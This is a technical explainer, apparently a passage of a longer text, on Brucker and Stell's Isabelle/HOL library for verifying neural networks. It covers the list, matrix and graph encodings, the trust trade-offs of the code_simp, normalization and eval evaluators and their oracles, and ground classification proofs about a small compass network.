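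- The inputs, weights and biases come from a commutative ring, a number system in which addition, subtraction and multiplication obey the usual rules.

The theorem does not require N to begin with an input layer or end with an output layer. A corresponding theorem starts from a matrix network.

The proof is by induction on the list of layers, with a separate case for each type of layer. Only the dense layer takes much work, because the proof must show that the sum over pairs in the list version equals the dot product with a column in the matrix version. One version multiplies input by weight and the other multiplies weight by input, so this case also uses the commutativity of multiplication.

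Unlike real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers do not form a commutative ring, because rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c). The theorem therefore does not imply that a list-based program and a matrix-based one would produce exactly the same output in TensorFlow's arithmetic.

The first assumption restricts the theorem to inputs of the right length. For a well-formed network N, the results about `None` cover the other inputs. If xs has the wrong length, N returns `None`, and so does M, because it is also well-formed and expects the same number of inputs. Together, these theorems show that the two networks agree on every list.

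### How far the graph matches the layers

Brucker and Stell's introduction to the library describes the graph model as being as expressive as the layered models. A dense layer could be translated into a graph by turning each weight into an arc and assigning each bias to its neuron. The importer produces such a graph from the same TensorFlow files. However, the library proves much less about graphs and layers than about lists and matrices.

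The theorems concern patterns of connections. Brucker and Stell define three functions that produce the arcs for a new layer at the end of a graph, and they prove the following:

- In a valid graph network, the arcs for an activation layer connect the old and new neurons one to one.
- In a valid graph network, the arcs for an output layer also connect them one to one, and all lead to `Out` neurons.
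- For a dense layer of n neurons, with n greater than 0 and a list of n weights, there is an arc from every old neuron to every new one.

None of these theorems is about the values that the network calculates. This matters for the dense layer, because the function that produces its arcs does not match the dense layers of the other encodings. It takes a single bias for all n neurons and only n weights, whereas a dense layer with k incoming values needs n biases and n × k weights. For each weight in the list, it creates an arc between every old neuron and every new one. The function that adds these arcs to a graph does not add a second, different arc between the same two neurons, so all connections in the layer end up with the same weight, the last one in the list. This method could not produce the first layer of compass, which has 27 different weights.

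The same theory defines a relation meant to hold between two layer functions f and g if they agree up to the order of their inputs and outputs, which would be a sensible way to compare a graph with a list. However, the condition omits g and compares f with a reordered version of f. Leaving the order unchanged satisfies the condition, so the relation holds between any two functions of the right type, a kind of error that the kernel cannot detect.

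The April 2026 edition of the library has no theorem that the graph's predictions equal those of the list or matrix version. Such a theorem would need to assume an input of the right length, because in the NOR example the graph returns 0.955 for the list [0], while the others return `None`. It would also have to exclude softmax and other functions that need a whole layer's totals. In their introduction, Brucker and Stell claim equivalence only for models that both kinds of encoding can represent.

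For compass, test inputs provide some evidence that the encodings agree. Brucker and Stell prove that the graph's outputs for four inputs are within 0.0001 of TensorFlow's predictions. The list and matrix versions are within 0.000001 on the imported test inputs. The graph and the lists can therefore differ only very slightly on those four inputs. To apply a property proved in the graph encoding to the list version, a user would still have to prove the missing theorem relating the two, at least for that network.

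### Choosing between lists and matrices

Brucker and Stell recommend starting with lists for most practical applications. They designed the list version for execution and usually prefer it for verifying a concrete network. They consider the matrix version more suitable for reasoning about the model itself, for instance proving a property of all networks of a certain kind.

Their code supports the advice on execution. The list version pairs up lists, applies a function to each element and adds up the results. Isabelle can run these ordinary functional programming operations directly, so the list examples import only the main theory of the list encoding. Jordan_Normal_Form defines a matrix by its dimensions and a function that gives the entry at each position. This definition is convenient in proofs but does not specify how to store a matrix and calculate with it. Both matrix examples therefore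 also import `Matrix_Impl`, a theory from the same AFP entry that makes the matrix operations executable.

The matrix version also needs extra lemmas. Brucker and Stell collected about 30 in a theory called `Matrix_Utils`. Many are simple facts, for example that a matrix made from a list of columns has as many columns as the list has elements, or that turning a matrix into lists and back gives the same matrix. Others relate products of vectors and matrices to sums over lists. The proof that lists and matrices agree also uses these lemmas, so not all of this work is due to the matrix encoding itself.

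The difference in proof effort is easiest to see in the line classifier, a network with four inputs and three outputs for which Brucker and Stell did the same proofs in both versions. The table uses Isabelle's names for proof methods. `simp` calls the simplifier, `auto` combines it with logical reasoning, and `argo` is a solver for linear arithmetic.

| Statement | Proof with lists | Proof with matrices |
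|---|---|---|
| A formula gives the outputs for every input | `auto` | `auto`, then normalization by evaluation, then `simp` with two lemmas about matrix dimensions |
| The output is the same for all inputs in a given range | `simp` | `simp`, then normalization by evaluation, then `argo` |
| Some result exists exactly when there are four inputs | `auto` | Two separate cases, each with its own proof |
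| Only three different outputs are possible | `simp` and `auto` | `simp` and `auto`, after unfolding the definition of a vector made from a list |

Each extra step is small, and the matrix proofs are still short. The network and the statements are the same, so the extra work comes entirely from the encoding.

Brucker and Stell also prove the range statements in a third way. They calculate with matrices but convert the input from a list and the result back to a list, and `simp` alone is again enough. Once Isabelle has the formula for the outputs, the difficulty therefore seems to be in showing that two vectors are equal, not in the arithmetic. A user who wants to prove a specific property of a matrix network can avoid much of this difficulty by stating the theorem about lists.

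Less evidence supports the other half of the advice, that matrices are better for general theorems. The formula f(vW + b) is easier to read than four operations on lists, and it matches the notation in mathematical papers. However, the library proves many of its general theorems for both versions, including the one about inputs of the wrong length, and the proofs have nearly the same structure and length. Matrices would most obviously help with Lipschitz continuity, but there Brucker and Stell had to define new types because the ordinary matrices did not fit Isabelle's theory of distances.

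In principle, a user could prove a property with lists and transfer it to matrices with the conversion theorem. For the line classifier, Brucker and Stell instead prove the formula for its outputs again with matrices. A transfer would first require a proof that the imported matrix network is the same as the converted list network. Their weight matrices are equal, but this would also have to be proved in Isabelle because the importer builds the matrix from a list of columns, while the conversion builds a matrix from rows and transposes it.

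## Rewriting, normalization by evaluation and generated code

All three encodings define their prediction functions by equations. One equation, for example, gives the outputs of a dense layer in terms of its inputs, weights and biases. Isabelle stores such equations as code equations, which are theorems with a function and its arguments on the left and the expression that replaces them on the right. Most come from definitions, and users can prove and add others.

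All three of Isabelle's evaluators calculate with code equations. The official tutorial, *Code generation from Isabelle/HOL theories* (Haftmann, 2025), compares their speed, their ability to handle expressions with variables, and the amount of software a user has to trust.

The NOR neuron from the import example is a convenient test case. With its weights and bias rounded to four places, its output for the input (1, 0) is 0.00836, or 209/25000. If `nor` is the network's prediction function in the list encoding, the statement to prove is

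nor [1, 0] = Some [209/25000]

This is a ground statement, so all three evaluators can prove it.

### Real numbers as exact fractions

The weights, biases and inputs are real numbers. Isabelle constructs real numbers from sequences of fractions that converge to them. This construction suits proofs about limits but doesn't help a computer add two weights, and an evaluator doesn't have to follow it. Haftmann explains that a user can choose different building blocks to represent a type during execution and prove code equations for them. In his example, a queue is defined as a single list, but the program uses a pair of lists because that is more efficient.

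For real numbers, Isabelle's library uses the function `Ratreal`, which converts a fraction to the corresponding real number. The library contains a proof of the equation

Ratreal p + Ratreal q = Ratreal (p + q)

and similar ones for subtraction, multiplication, division and comparisons. The fractions in turn are pairs of whole numbers with no common factor and a positive denominator.

For the NOR neuron with input (1, 0), the weighted inputs add up to −47319/10000, and the bias is 22737/10000. The code equation for adding fractions gives −245820000/100000000, which reduces to −12291/5000. The hard sigmoid compares this total with −5/2 and 5/2. Since the total lies between them, the function multiplies it by 1/5 and adds 1/2, which gives exactly 209/25000.

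These exact fractions get longer from layer to layer. In the April 2026 edition, the weights of compass have up to nine decimal places. For whole-number inputs, its outputs can therefore have 18 decimal places, and another dense layer of the same kind could add nine more.

Fractions are enough to compute any activation function that needs only comparisons, absolute values and the four basic operations, such as linear, ReLU, hard sigmoid or softsign. They are also enough for ELU and SELU when the neuron's total is positive, because these functions use the exponential only for totals up to 0.

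### Simplifier rewriting

The proof method `code_simp` applies code equations one after another. For the NOR neuron, the calculation looks like this in outline, with decimals instead of fractions:

```
nor [1, 0]
= Some [hard_sigmoid (1 · (−4.7319) + 0 · (−4.6107) + 2.2737)]
= Some [hard_sigmoid (−2.4582)]
= Some [if −2.4582 < −2.5 then 0
        else if −2.4582 > 2.5 then 1
        else 0.2 · (−2.4582) + 0.5]
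= Some [0.2 · (−2.4582) + 0.5]
= Some [0.00836]
```

Each line stands for many small steps. In each step, the simplifier looks for a code equation whose left side matches part of the current expression. It fills in the values of the equation's variables, and the kernel then produces a theorem that the old expression equals the new one. The kernel links the steps by deriving a = c from a = b and b = c. The final theorem is that the claim equals True, and the claim follows from it.

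The reader therefore has to trust only the kernel and the definitions, and Haftmann ranks this method highest for trust.

`code_simp` also accepts free variables. Brucker and Stell use it to prove that their Taylor polynomial of degree 2 equals 1 + x + x²/2 for every real number x. It expands the sum in the definition, and the ordinary simplifier then finishes the proof.

The method is slow because the kernel does arithmetic by logical inference. In Isabelle, a numeral is a term built from binary digits, and 47319 has 16 of them. Adding such numbers takes at least one rewriting step per digit, and multiplying them takes many more. Reducing a fraction also requires finding the greatest common divisor, which takes a series of divisions. At each step, Isabelle has to find a matching equation and create a new theorem.

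### Normalization by evaluation

Normalization by evaluation translates the expression and its code equations into an ML program, runs the program and translates the result back into a term in normal form, to which no further equation applies. Isabelle's proof method for this is called `normalization`.

An ordinary program could not do this for expressions with variables, because it needs a value for every variable. Aehlig, Haftmann and Nipkow (2012), in *A compiled implementation of normalisation by evaluation*, solve this problem with a single ML type for all values. It has three constructors:

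- `Const` contains a name and a list of arguments. It represents data such as lists, and also function calls to which no equation applies.
- `Var` represents a free variable, possibly with arguments.
- `Clo` contains a function that is still waiting for some of its arguments.

Suppose that a function `dot` multiplies matching elements of two lists and adds up the products. It has two equations, one for two empty lists and one for two lists that each have a first element. In simplified form, the compiled version is:

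```
fun dot [Const ("Nil", []), Const ("Nil", [])] = Const ("0", [])
  | dot [Const ("Cons", [ws, w]), Const ("Cons", [xs, x])] =
      plus [dot [ws, xs], times [w, x]]
  | dot [ws, xs] = Const ("dot", [ws, xs])
```

`Nil` is the empty list, and `Cons` adds an element to the front of a list. Arguments appear in reverse order to make it easy to attach another one. The first two clauses correspond to the code equations. The last clause, which has no corresponding equation, applies when the others do not, for instance because one of the lists is a variable. It returns the call to `dot` as data.

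For the input (1, 0), the program never uses this last clause of `dot`. It calculates the sum −4.7319, adds the bias, applies the hard sigmoid and compares the result with 209/25000. The whole statement evaluates to `Const ("True", [])`, which Isabelle reads back as the logical constant True.

With a variable x as the second input, the program does as much as it can. It multiplies 1 by −4.7319, but the code equations for multiplication need two fractions, so x · (−4.6107) remains as it is. The total then has no definite value, and neither does the comparison with −2.5. As Aehlig and colleagues describe, Isabelle leaves a function call unchanged if its equation starts with a case distinction that the program cannot decide. The normal form is therefore roughly

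Some [hard_sigmoid (−4.7319 + x · (−4.6107) + 2.2737)]

The program does not even combine −4.7319 with 2.2737, because the term with x is between them and no code equation reorders the terms. A user can add such equations, as Aehlig and colleagues do for the associativity of joining lists.

The result enters the logic as an equation between the original expression and its normal form. The kernel has not derived this equation, so Isabelle accepts it through an oracle. The kernel checks the rewriting that prepares the expression for evaluation and the rewriting that makes the result more readable. Between these steps, the reader has to trust the translation into a program, the ML compiler and the conversion back into a term. The conversion has to restore the types that the program discards, which can be ambiguous unless the result is True.

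Aehlig and Nipkow (2008), in *Normalization by Evaluation*, modelled the central idea of the method in Isabelle and proved that, if the evaluation succeeds, its result is equivalent to the input and in normal form. The proof covers this model but not the ML code that Isabelle runs. The implementation also has extensions for case distinctions and for equations in which a variable appears twice on the left. Aehlig and colleagues justify these extensions informally and note that, with them, the result may not be fully in normal form.

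Normalization by evaluation is much faster than rewriting because compiled ML code does the substitution and matching, and it doesn't have to prove a theorem for each step. But every value still carries a label such as `Const`, and even a simple number is a structure that the program has to take apart.

### Generated-code execution

The proof method `eval` uses a more direct translation. Its version of the same function is close to what a programmer would write:

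```
fun dot [] [] = zero
  | dot (x :: xs) (w :: ws) = plus (times x w) (dot xs ws)
```

Here lists are ordinary ML lists, and there is no clause for variables. Isabelle proves the NOR statement as follows:

1. It collects the code equations for all functions in the statement, then those for the functions that these equations use, and so on.
2. A preprocessor rewrites the equations into forms that run better. For instance, it can replace a test for membership in a set with a search through a list. The kernel checks this step.
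3. Isabelle translates the equations into a small intermediate language and prints the program in Standard ML.
4. The ML compiler compiles the program, which then runs and returns `true`.
5. An oracle turns this answer into the theorem that the statement equals True.

If the program returns `false`, the proof fails, and Isabelle does not prove the negation either. To prove that the output is not 1/2, a user has to state that as the goal, so that the program can return `true`. The proof also fails if the program raises an exception because no equation matches.

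The statement must not contain free variables, because the program would have no values for them. It can quantify over every input in a given list, since a program can check each element.

Running generated code is the fastest of the three evaluation methods because each logical type has its own ML type and the program does not have to build terms. In tests with Isabelle 2011, Aehlig and colleagues found it 10 to 20 times faster than normalization by evaluation, which was at least 45 times faster than rewriting. Speed also depends on how the program represents integers. By default, it constructs them from binary digits, but it uses ML's built-in integers if the user loads the library theory `Code_Target_Int`.

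That replacement is an adaptation, a rule by which the printing step uses existing ML code for part of the logic. Isabelle doesn't check adaptations. Haftmann advises users to avoid writing their own "at any cost", because it is easy to introduce subtle errors without noticing. The reader of a proof by `eval` has to trust the translation, the printing, the compiler and every adaptation active at the time. Normalization by evaluation compiles the intermediate program in its own way, so adaptations do not affect it.

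Isabelle's library contains an adaptation that is unsound for proofs. The theory `Code_Real_Approx_By_Float` maps real numbers to the machine's floating-point numbers, with a comment that this is inconsistent. The theory ends with a proof of False, from which any statement follows. The proof uses an existing theorem that cos(π/2) = 0. The floating-point result is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so `eval` proves that cos(π/2) is not 0, which contradicts the theorem.

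The mapping is still useful for producing programs. *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (Chevallier and Whyte, 2022) generates OCaml code from Isabelle to train networks, and this code also uses floating-point numbers instead of real numbers. This does not affect the soundness of the logic, because the paper does not turn the programs' results into theorems.

### Listing the oracles behind a theorem

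Both `normalization` and `eval` depend on oracles, while `code_simp` does not. According to the Isabelle (2019) implementation manual, the kernel tags each use of an oracle in the theorem's derivation.

The command `thm_oracles`, followed by the name of a theorem, displays these tags. Isabelle's lead developer, whose user name is wenzelm, introduced it in 2019 (*added command 'thm_oracles'*). The command follows all dependencies, so it also finds an oracle used to prove a lemma that the theorem depends on only indirectly. The list contains `holds_by_evaluation` for a proof by `eval` and `normalization_by_evaluation` for a proof by `normalization`. It is empty if the proof and everything it depends on went through the kernel.

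Each entry gives the name of the oracle and, if Isabelle has recorded it, the proposition that the oracle accepted. It does not list the adaptations that a proof by `eval` relies on. If a user had loaded the floating-point theory, the entry would still show only `holds_by_evaluation`, so a reader also has to check which theories the development imports.

### The `nn_proof_mode` setting

The import command has to prove that a network is well formed, and `nn_proof_mode` determines how. Brucker and Stell define the setting in the theory `NN_Common`, with five possible values:

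| Value | Isabelle function | Result | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| `safe` | `Code_Simp.dynamic_tac` | Facts proved by simplifier rewriting | none |
| `nbe` | `Nbe.dynamic_conv` | Facts proved by normalization by evaluation | `normalization_by_evaluation` |
| `eval` | `Code_Runtime.dynamic_holds_conv` | Facts proved by generated-code execution | `holds_by_evaluation` |
| `sorry` | `Proof.global_skip_proof` | Facts accepted without proof | `skip_proof` |
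| `skip` | none | No facts | none |

Any other value causes an error. The default is `nbe`, so a user who doesn't change the setting relies on an oracle. Only `safe` produces the facts through the kernel alone.

The modes also differ in how they handle a statement that does not reduce to True. `nbe` replaces the statement with its normal form and closes the proof only if that is True. Otherwise, the normal form remains as an open goal, which can show a user where the calculation got stuck. `eval` either closes the proof or fails.

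The compass and grid examples switch back to `nbe` after an import with `eval`, but this does not affect existing facts. The theorem that compass returns a result for every list of nine numbers relies on compass being well-formed, which was proved with `eval`. The theorem therefore carries the `holds_by_evaluation` tag even if the rest of its proof goes through the kernel, and so does every later theorem that uses it. A user who wants to avoid the oracle can write `declare [[nn_proof_mode = safe]]` before the import and accept a longer wait.

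With `skip`, the import still defines the network but does not generate the theorems about its well-formedness. A later proof that refers to one of them fails, so nobody can mistake an unproved statement for a theorem.

The `sorry` value is more dangerous, because the theorems exist under their usual names. If one neuron of a layer had eight weights instead of nine, Isabelle would still accept that the network is well formed, and a user could derive a contradiction from this. Makarius defines the oracle in *Pure/skip_proof.ML* as the identity function, which returns any proposition it is given as a theorem.

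According to Isabelle's reference manual, the `sorry` command works only during interactive development or with the option `quick_and_dirty`, which keeps unfinished proofs out of ordinary batch builds. However, Brucker and Stell's code always calls `Proof.global_skip_proof` with the value `true`, which marks the proof as interactive. The `sorry` mode should therefore also work in a batch build without that option, so a successful build does not rule out its use. `thm_oracles` still shows the `skip_proof` tag.

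### Activation functions with exponentials

Fractions are not enough for sigmoid, softmax and the other functions that contain an exponential. Isabelle defines eᵛ as the sum of an infinite series:

eᵛ = 1 + v + v²/2! + v³/3! + …

A program cannot add up infinitely many terms. Even if it could, `Ratreal` could not represent the result, which is irrational unless v is 0. If the NOR neuron used the ordinary sigmoid, `eval` would fail. The other two evaluators would stop at an expression that still contains the exponential or its series, and they could not decide whether it is less than 1/2.

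If only the class matters, a user can avoid the problem for softmax in the last layer by proving once that softmax does not change the class, and then evaluating the network without it. This does not work for functions in earlier layers, because later calculations depend on their exact values.

Brucker and Stell define Taylor versions of sigmoid, softmax, swish, ELU, SELU and several other functions. These versions stop the series after the term of degree n, and all of them can run on fractions. An ordinary TensorFlow export does not use them, so someone has to substitute them.

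The effect of this substitution depends strongly on n. For the input (0, 0), the NOR neuron's total is 2.2737, and its output should be close to 1. With the ordinary sigmoid and with Taylor versions of it, the outputs are:

| Activation function | Output for (0, 0) |
|---|---|
| Taylor sigmoid, degree 2 | 0.4327 |
| Taylor sigmoid, degree 4 | 0.6823 |
| Taylor sigmoid, degree 6 | 0.8687 |
| Taylor sigmoid, degree 8 | 0.9037 |
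| Taylor sigmoid, degree 10 | 0.9065 |
| Ordinary sigmoid | 0.9067 |

If outputs above 1/2 count as 1, the degree-2 version gets NOR wrong for this input. Its output peaks at 2/3 when the total is 1 and falls toward 0 for larger totals, while the ordinary sigmoid rises toward 1. At a total of 5, the degree-2 version gives 0.105, compared with 0.993 for the ordinary sigmoid.

A higher degree moves the problem farther from 0 but does not remove it. Taylor polynomials of even degree are always positive, so the softmax versions made from them give positive outputs that add up to 1. But these polynomials decrease for sufficiently negative totals, which can change the order of the classes. Polynomials of odd degree always increase, but they become negative. The odd versions of softmax can therefore give negative outputs, and the odd versions of sigmoid divide by 0 at one point. In Isabelle, dividing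 by 0 gives 0, so the evaluation continues without an error. Anyone who uses a Taylor version needs a bound on the totals that can occur.

The proof method `approximation`, from Isabelle's library, works with the real exponential. It proves inequalities by calculating a lower and an upper bound for each part of an expression. Suppose that the NOR neuron uses the ordinary sigmoid and that the claim is that its output for (1, 0) is less than 1/10. The output is

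1/(1 + e^2.4582)

For instance, the method could find that the exponential is between 11.68 and 11.69, so the output is between 0.0788 and 0.0789, which proves the claim. This is a proof about the original activation function, unlike a calculation with a Taylor approximation.

The user first has to reduce the network to a formula like this one. Brucker and Stell's method `predict_layer` helps by rewriting with a fixed set of equations. Their method `forced_approximation` then tries `approximation` with 15 bits of precision, followed by 30, 60 and 120 bits if earlier attempts fail. Higher precision gives tighter bounds, which help when a value is very close to the limit in the claim.

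The `approximation` method can't prove that an output equals a fraction exactly, because its lower and upper bounds always differ. It calculates these bounds with generated code, so it also depends on an oracle.

### The case for accepting a proof by `eval`

A lemma proved by `eval` has a weaker guarantee than one that the kernel has checked. A fault in the kernel could make either lemma wrong, but an error in the code generator, an adaptation or the compiled program can affect only the lemma proved by `eval`. Such an error might also make it possible to prove False, and from it every other statement, as with the floating-point theory.

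Speed is the main reason to accept the weaker guarantee, because networks need a large number of multiplications and a proof that never finishes guarantees nothing. Aehlig and colleagues mention a precedent in the Flyspeck project, which formally proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. Part of the work was a huge enumeration of graphs, which Isabelle carried out with its evaluator for ground terms.

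Part of the additional software is the ML compiler, which anyone who trusts Isabelle's kernel already trusts to a large extent, because the kernel is an ML program and the same ML system compiles both it and the generated code. A compiler bug could still affect the generated code without affecting the kernel. The equations in the generated program are theorems. Haftmann notes that if the code generator works correctly and no adaptations are used, the program can only produce results that also follow in the logic.

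For an imported network, a mistake elsewhere may also be more likely. Nobody has verified the import program, and the theorem is about exact arithmetic while TensorFlow rounds. Replacing `eval` with `safe` would fix neither problem, but it would remove one possible source of error, so the reader would not have to estimate how likely that error is.

Haftmann describes a way to use generated code without an oracle, in which a program finds an answer and the kernel then checks it. For example, the program divides two large numbers, and the kernel only multiplies the quotient by the divisor to check the result. This works well when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A network's output has no obvious shortcut of this kind, because checking a weighted sum means calculating it again.

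Another possibility is to verify the translation itself. *A Verified Compiler from Isabelle/HOL to CakeML* (Hupel and Nipkow, 2018) combines a translation that produces a proof each time it runs with a verified compiler for CakeML, a dialect of ML. Brucker and Stell's proof modes do not use this compiler.

In the existing framework, the simplest precaution is to repeat some of the proofs with a different evaluator. `normalization` shares part of the translation with `eval` but not its printing rules or data types, so an error in a printing rule would probably make the repeated proof fail. `code_simp` avoids the translation into ML. The NOR statement is small enough for all three evaluators. For a larger network, a user could recheck a few predictions with `code_simp` and use `eval` for the rest.

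## Properties proved by running the network on given inputs

Isabelle can settle a ground statement about a classifier by running the network on the inputs in the statement, usually with the method `eval`. Brucker and Stell prove such statements about compass to show that its outputs match TensorFlow's and that it assigns four images to the right classes.

### Four arrows on nine pixels

Compass takes an image of three by three pixels as nine numbers, row by row from the top left. Its classes are northwest (NW), northeast (NE), southeast (SE) and southwest (SW), numbered from 0 to 3. Brucker and Stell import one image of each from a text file:

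```
NW        NE        SE        SW
1 1 1     1 1 1     1 0 1     1 0 1
1 1 0     0 1 1     0 1 1     1 1 0
1 0 1     1 0 1     1 1 1     1 1 1
```

If a 1 represents a dark pixel, each image shows an arrow pointing to a corner of the square. The arrow consists of the two sides that meet in that corner and the diagonal that leads to it. The center and the four corners are dark in every image, so only the middle pixels of the four sides vary. For example, the top middle pixel is dark in the two northern arrows, and the left middle pixel is dark in the two western arrows.

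The proof document prints two different sets of weights and biases for the network's two dense layers. One set is in `model/model.json`, which all the imports of compass read. It also appears in the `json` version of the network and in the Archive of Formal Proofs' handwritten graph, which Isabelle has proved equal to the imported one.

The other set of weights appears only in the handwritten networks of the list and matrix theories. Its first weight is −0.28655, compared with 0.66846 in `model.json`. It may come from another training run, since it gives a network that performs the same task with different outputs. Both networks assign the NW image to class 0, but the first output is about 5.44 with the handwritten weights and 1.10 with the imported ones. The theorems about agreement and classification concern the imported network, so the following calculation uses the weights from `model.json`.

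### From the NW image to its four outputs

Seven pixels of the NW image are 1 and two are 0. Each neuron in the first layer therefore adds up seven of its nine weights and its bias. For the first neuron, this gives

0.66846 − 1.29528 − 0.28580 + 1.73002 + 0.63919 − 0.45270 − 0.18450 + 0.00708 = 0.82647

The other two neurons output 1.17704 and 1.67082. The first neuron in the last layer multiplies these three values by its weights and adds its bias:

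0.04109 · 0.82647 + 0.14860 · 1.17704 + 0.24456 · 1.67082 + 0.47921 = 1.0967

The same calculation for the remaining neurons and images gives these outputs:

| Image | Output 0 (NW) | Output 1 (NE) | Output 2 (SE) | Output 3 (SW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NW | **1.097** | −1.374 | −1.692 | −0.879 |
| NE | 1.133 | **5.885** | 1.682 | −8.219 |
| SE | 0.843 | −1.489 | **3.479** | −2.215 |
| SW | 0.806 | −8.749 | 0.105 | **5.125** |

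The largest output in each row is the intended one. However, output 0 hardly varies with the direction of the arrow and is slightly higher for the NE image than for the NW image. The network classifies the NW image correctly because the other three outputs are low. It also classifies a blank image (nine zeros) as NW, because output 0 is then about 0.492 and the others are negative.

### Agreement with TensorFlow

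To compare the imported network with the original, Brucker and Stell first define when two numbers agree. For a tolerance ε, the numbers a and b agree if

|a − b| ≤ ε

They extend this to the optional results of the prediction functions. `Some xs` agrees with `Some ys` if the numbers at each position agree. `None` agrees with `None`, but not with a list of outputs.

The function `checkget_result_list` checks this and returns both the network's result and the truth value, so a user who runs it with Isabelle's `value` command can see the calculated outputs as well as whether they agree. For theorems, a second function keeps only the truth value.

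The definition for a whole test set takes a list of inputs x₁, x₂, …, a prediction function P and a list of recorded outputs y₁, y₂, …. It requires P(xᵢ) to agree with `Some yᵢ` for every pair. In Isabelle's notation, with a tolerance of one millionth, this is

`0.000001 |=l {input} P {predictions}`

`input` and `predictions` are the names of two imported text files, one with the test inputs and one with TensorFlow's outputs for them. Brucker and Stell prove the following about compass:

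| Encoding | Inputs compared | Tolerance | Proof method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | The first four | 0.0001 | `normalization` |
| Lists | The first four | 0.001 | `normalization` |
| Lists | The whole file | 0.000001 | `eval` |
| Matrices | The first four | 0.001 | `eval` |
| Matrices | The whole file | 0.000001 | `eval` |

The lemmas allow a tolerance because TensorFlow rounds to 32-bit numbers and Isabelle does not, but rounding alone would not require a tolerance as large as 0.001. Neighboring 32-bit numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.00000012 apart, so rounding changes a value in this range by at most about 0.00000006. A network as small as compass does only a few dozen additions and multiplications, so its outputs should be off by roughly a millionth at most. The lemmas with a tolerance of 0.000001 support this estimate.

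The looser lemmas still have some use alongside the tighter ones. In the list version, their proof uses `normalization`, which relies on a different translation from the one `eval` uses. They also guard against missing data. The definition for a whole test set pairs inputs with recorded outputs and stops at the end of the shorter list. If the predictions file had only one row, Isabelle would compare only one pair, and if the file were empty, the statement would be true without any comparison. The looser lemmas refer to the first four rows individually, so Isabelle could not have evaluated them if either file had fewer than four.

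The same problem can occur within a row, because the comparison of two output lists also stops at the end of the shorter one. A row with a single recorded number would agree with the network if that number matched the first output. The compass theories contain no lemma about the size of the two files. A user could easily add one, since a claim about the length of an imported list is also a ground statement that `eval` can check.

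The two versions also agree on the class if each output differs by at most ε and TensorFlow's largest output exceeds each of the others by more than 2ε. In Isabelle, that output can be lower by at most ε and the others higher by at most ε, so it is still the largest. With ε = 0.000001, a gap of more than 0.000002 is enough. The smallest gap for the four arrows is 1.976, for NW.

The converse does not hold, because compass can choose the right class with the wrong weights, like the NOR neuron with its weights swapped. The file stores the 27 weights of the first layer pixel by pixel. If the importer cut this sequence into three lists of nine, the sizes would be right, but most of the weights would belong to the wrong pixel or neuron. The network would still assign the NW image to class 0, with an output of about 1.186 instead of 1.097. Comparing this output with TensorFlow's would reveal the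 error even with the looser tolerance of 0.001. Checking the class would not reveal it until someone tried the NE image, which the faulty network would assign to SW.

For the line classifier, a network that detects lines in two-by-two-pixel images, Brucker and Stell write the same condition using intervals. They replace each recorded output y with the interval from y − 0.000001 to y + 0.000001 and check that the network's output lies in it. The proof uses the simplifier and a formula they have already proved for the network's outputs.

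### Expected labels and classes

Agreement with TensorFlow shows that the import worked, but not that the network classifies inputs correctly. If the trained network misclassified NE as SE, a faithful import would do the same. To check correctness, a user needs expected labels that do not come from the network.

Brucker and Stell define agreement with labels using lists of expected outputs, such as [0, 1, 0, 0] for NE. For each input, the network must return a list whose largest element is in the same position as that of the expected list. A result of `None` always counts as a failure. Brucker and Stell describe this check as weaker than comparing the outputs, because it ignores how large the values are. They apply it to the line classifier, with the inputs in one small file and the labels in another.

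For compass, they use a definition that concerns one image at a time. In ordinary notation, it is

classify_as xs n ⟺ P(xs) = Some ys and pos_of_max ys = Some n, for some list ys

The function `pos_of_max` returns the earliest position of the largest element in a list. Its result is optional because an empty list has no largest element. An input of the wrong length has no class under this definition, since P returns `None` for it.

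Brucker and Stell then state one lemma for each arrow:

| Lemma | Image | Class |
|---|---|---|
| `classify_NW` | `compass!0` | 0 |
| `classify_NE` | `compass!1` | 1 |
| `classify_SE` | `compass!2` | 2 |
| `classify_SW` | `compass!3` | 3 |

`compass!0` is the first row of the imported image file. Four earlier lemmas list each row's pixels, so a reader can see which images the theorems are about without opening the file. Isabelle proves all four classifications with `eval`, first for the list version and then for the matrix version.

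Each proof is only a calculation, so the proof of `classify_NW` does not show how weakly output 0 responds to the arrow's direction.

### The digit classifier of 2023

The case study in Brucker and Stell's 2023 paper is a classifier of digits on a dot-matrix display. Such a display suits ground proofs because it has only ten intended images if each digit has one pattern. Ten classification lemmas like those for compass would then cover everything a properly working display shows, but not a display with a broken dot or a camera image of the display.

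The paper's abstract does not give the number of dots, the layers, the activation functions or the lemmas proved. Readers need to consult the full paper or the Zenodo dataset (record 7418170), which contains the Isabelle theories and their generated documentation, for these details. The compass example can therefore illustrate how such a proof works, but it cannot replace the results about digits.

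The library entry does not include the digit classifier, but the entry's list theory for compass collects the definition of the network's layers under the name `digits_defs`. This suggests that Brucker and Stell adapted the theory from their earlier work on digits.

### What the four images leave open

The classification lemmas apply to four images and to no others. If every pixel is either 0 or 1, there are 512 possible images, so the lemmas leave 508 open. One of these is:

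```
1 1 0
1 1 0
0 0 1
```

This image is the NW arrow without its top right and bottom left corners. Brucker and Stell's library defines the Hamming distance between two lists as the number of positions in which they differ. By this measure, the image is closest to NW, at distance 2, compared with 4 for NE and SW and 6 for SE. It is symmetric about the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, so it looks no more like SW than like NE.

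With the imported weights, however, the network outputs about 0.806, −3.546, −1.570 and 1.794, and classifies the input as SW. `eval` could prove this as easily as it proves the four published lemmas, and the result would not contradict them. Whether SW is an error depends on what the network should do with damaged arrows, which none of the lemmas specify.

The four arrows are also a weak test of the import because five of the nine pixels are dark in all of them. If the importer swapped the weights of the two top corners in every first-layer neuron, the outputs for all four arrows would stay the same. Comparing these outputs would not reveal the error, however small the tolerance.

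There is a further overlap. If one adds the NW and SE images pixel by pixel, the result is the same as for the NE and SW images. Since all the activation functions in compass are the identity, the outputs must satisfy the same relation:

outputs(SW) = outputs(NW) + outputs(SE) − outputs(NE)

For output 3, for example, −0.879 − 2.215 + 8.219 = 5.125. The fourth arrow's output can therefore be calculated from the other three without running the network, so the four arrows provide only three independent equations for the ten unknown numbers that determine each output.

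This matters for the agreement lemmas if the test inputs are the same four arrows. The proof document names the input file but does not show its contents, so readers have to inspect the file separately to judge how strong these lemmas are. The blank image and the nine images with a single dark pixel would be much better test inputs, since together they determine all ten numbers up to small errors.

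### Ground proofs compared with TensorFlow tests

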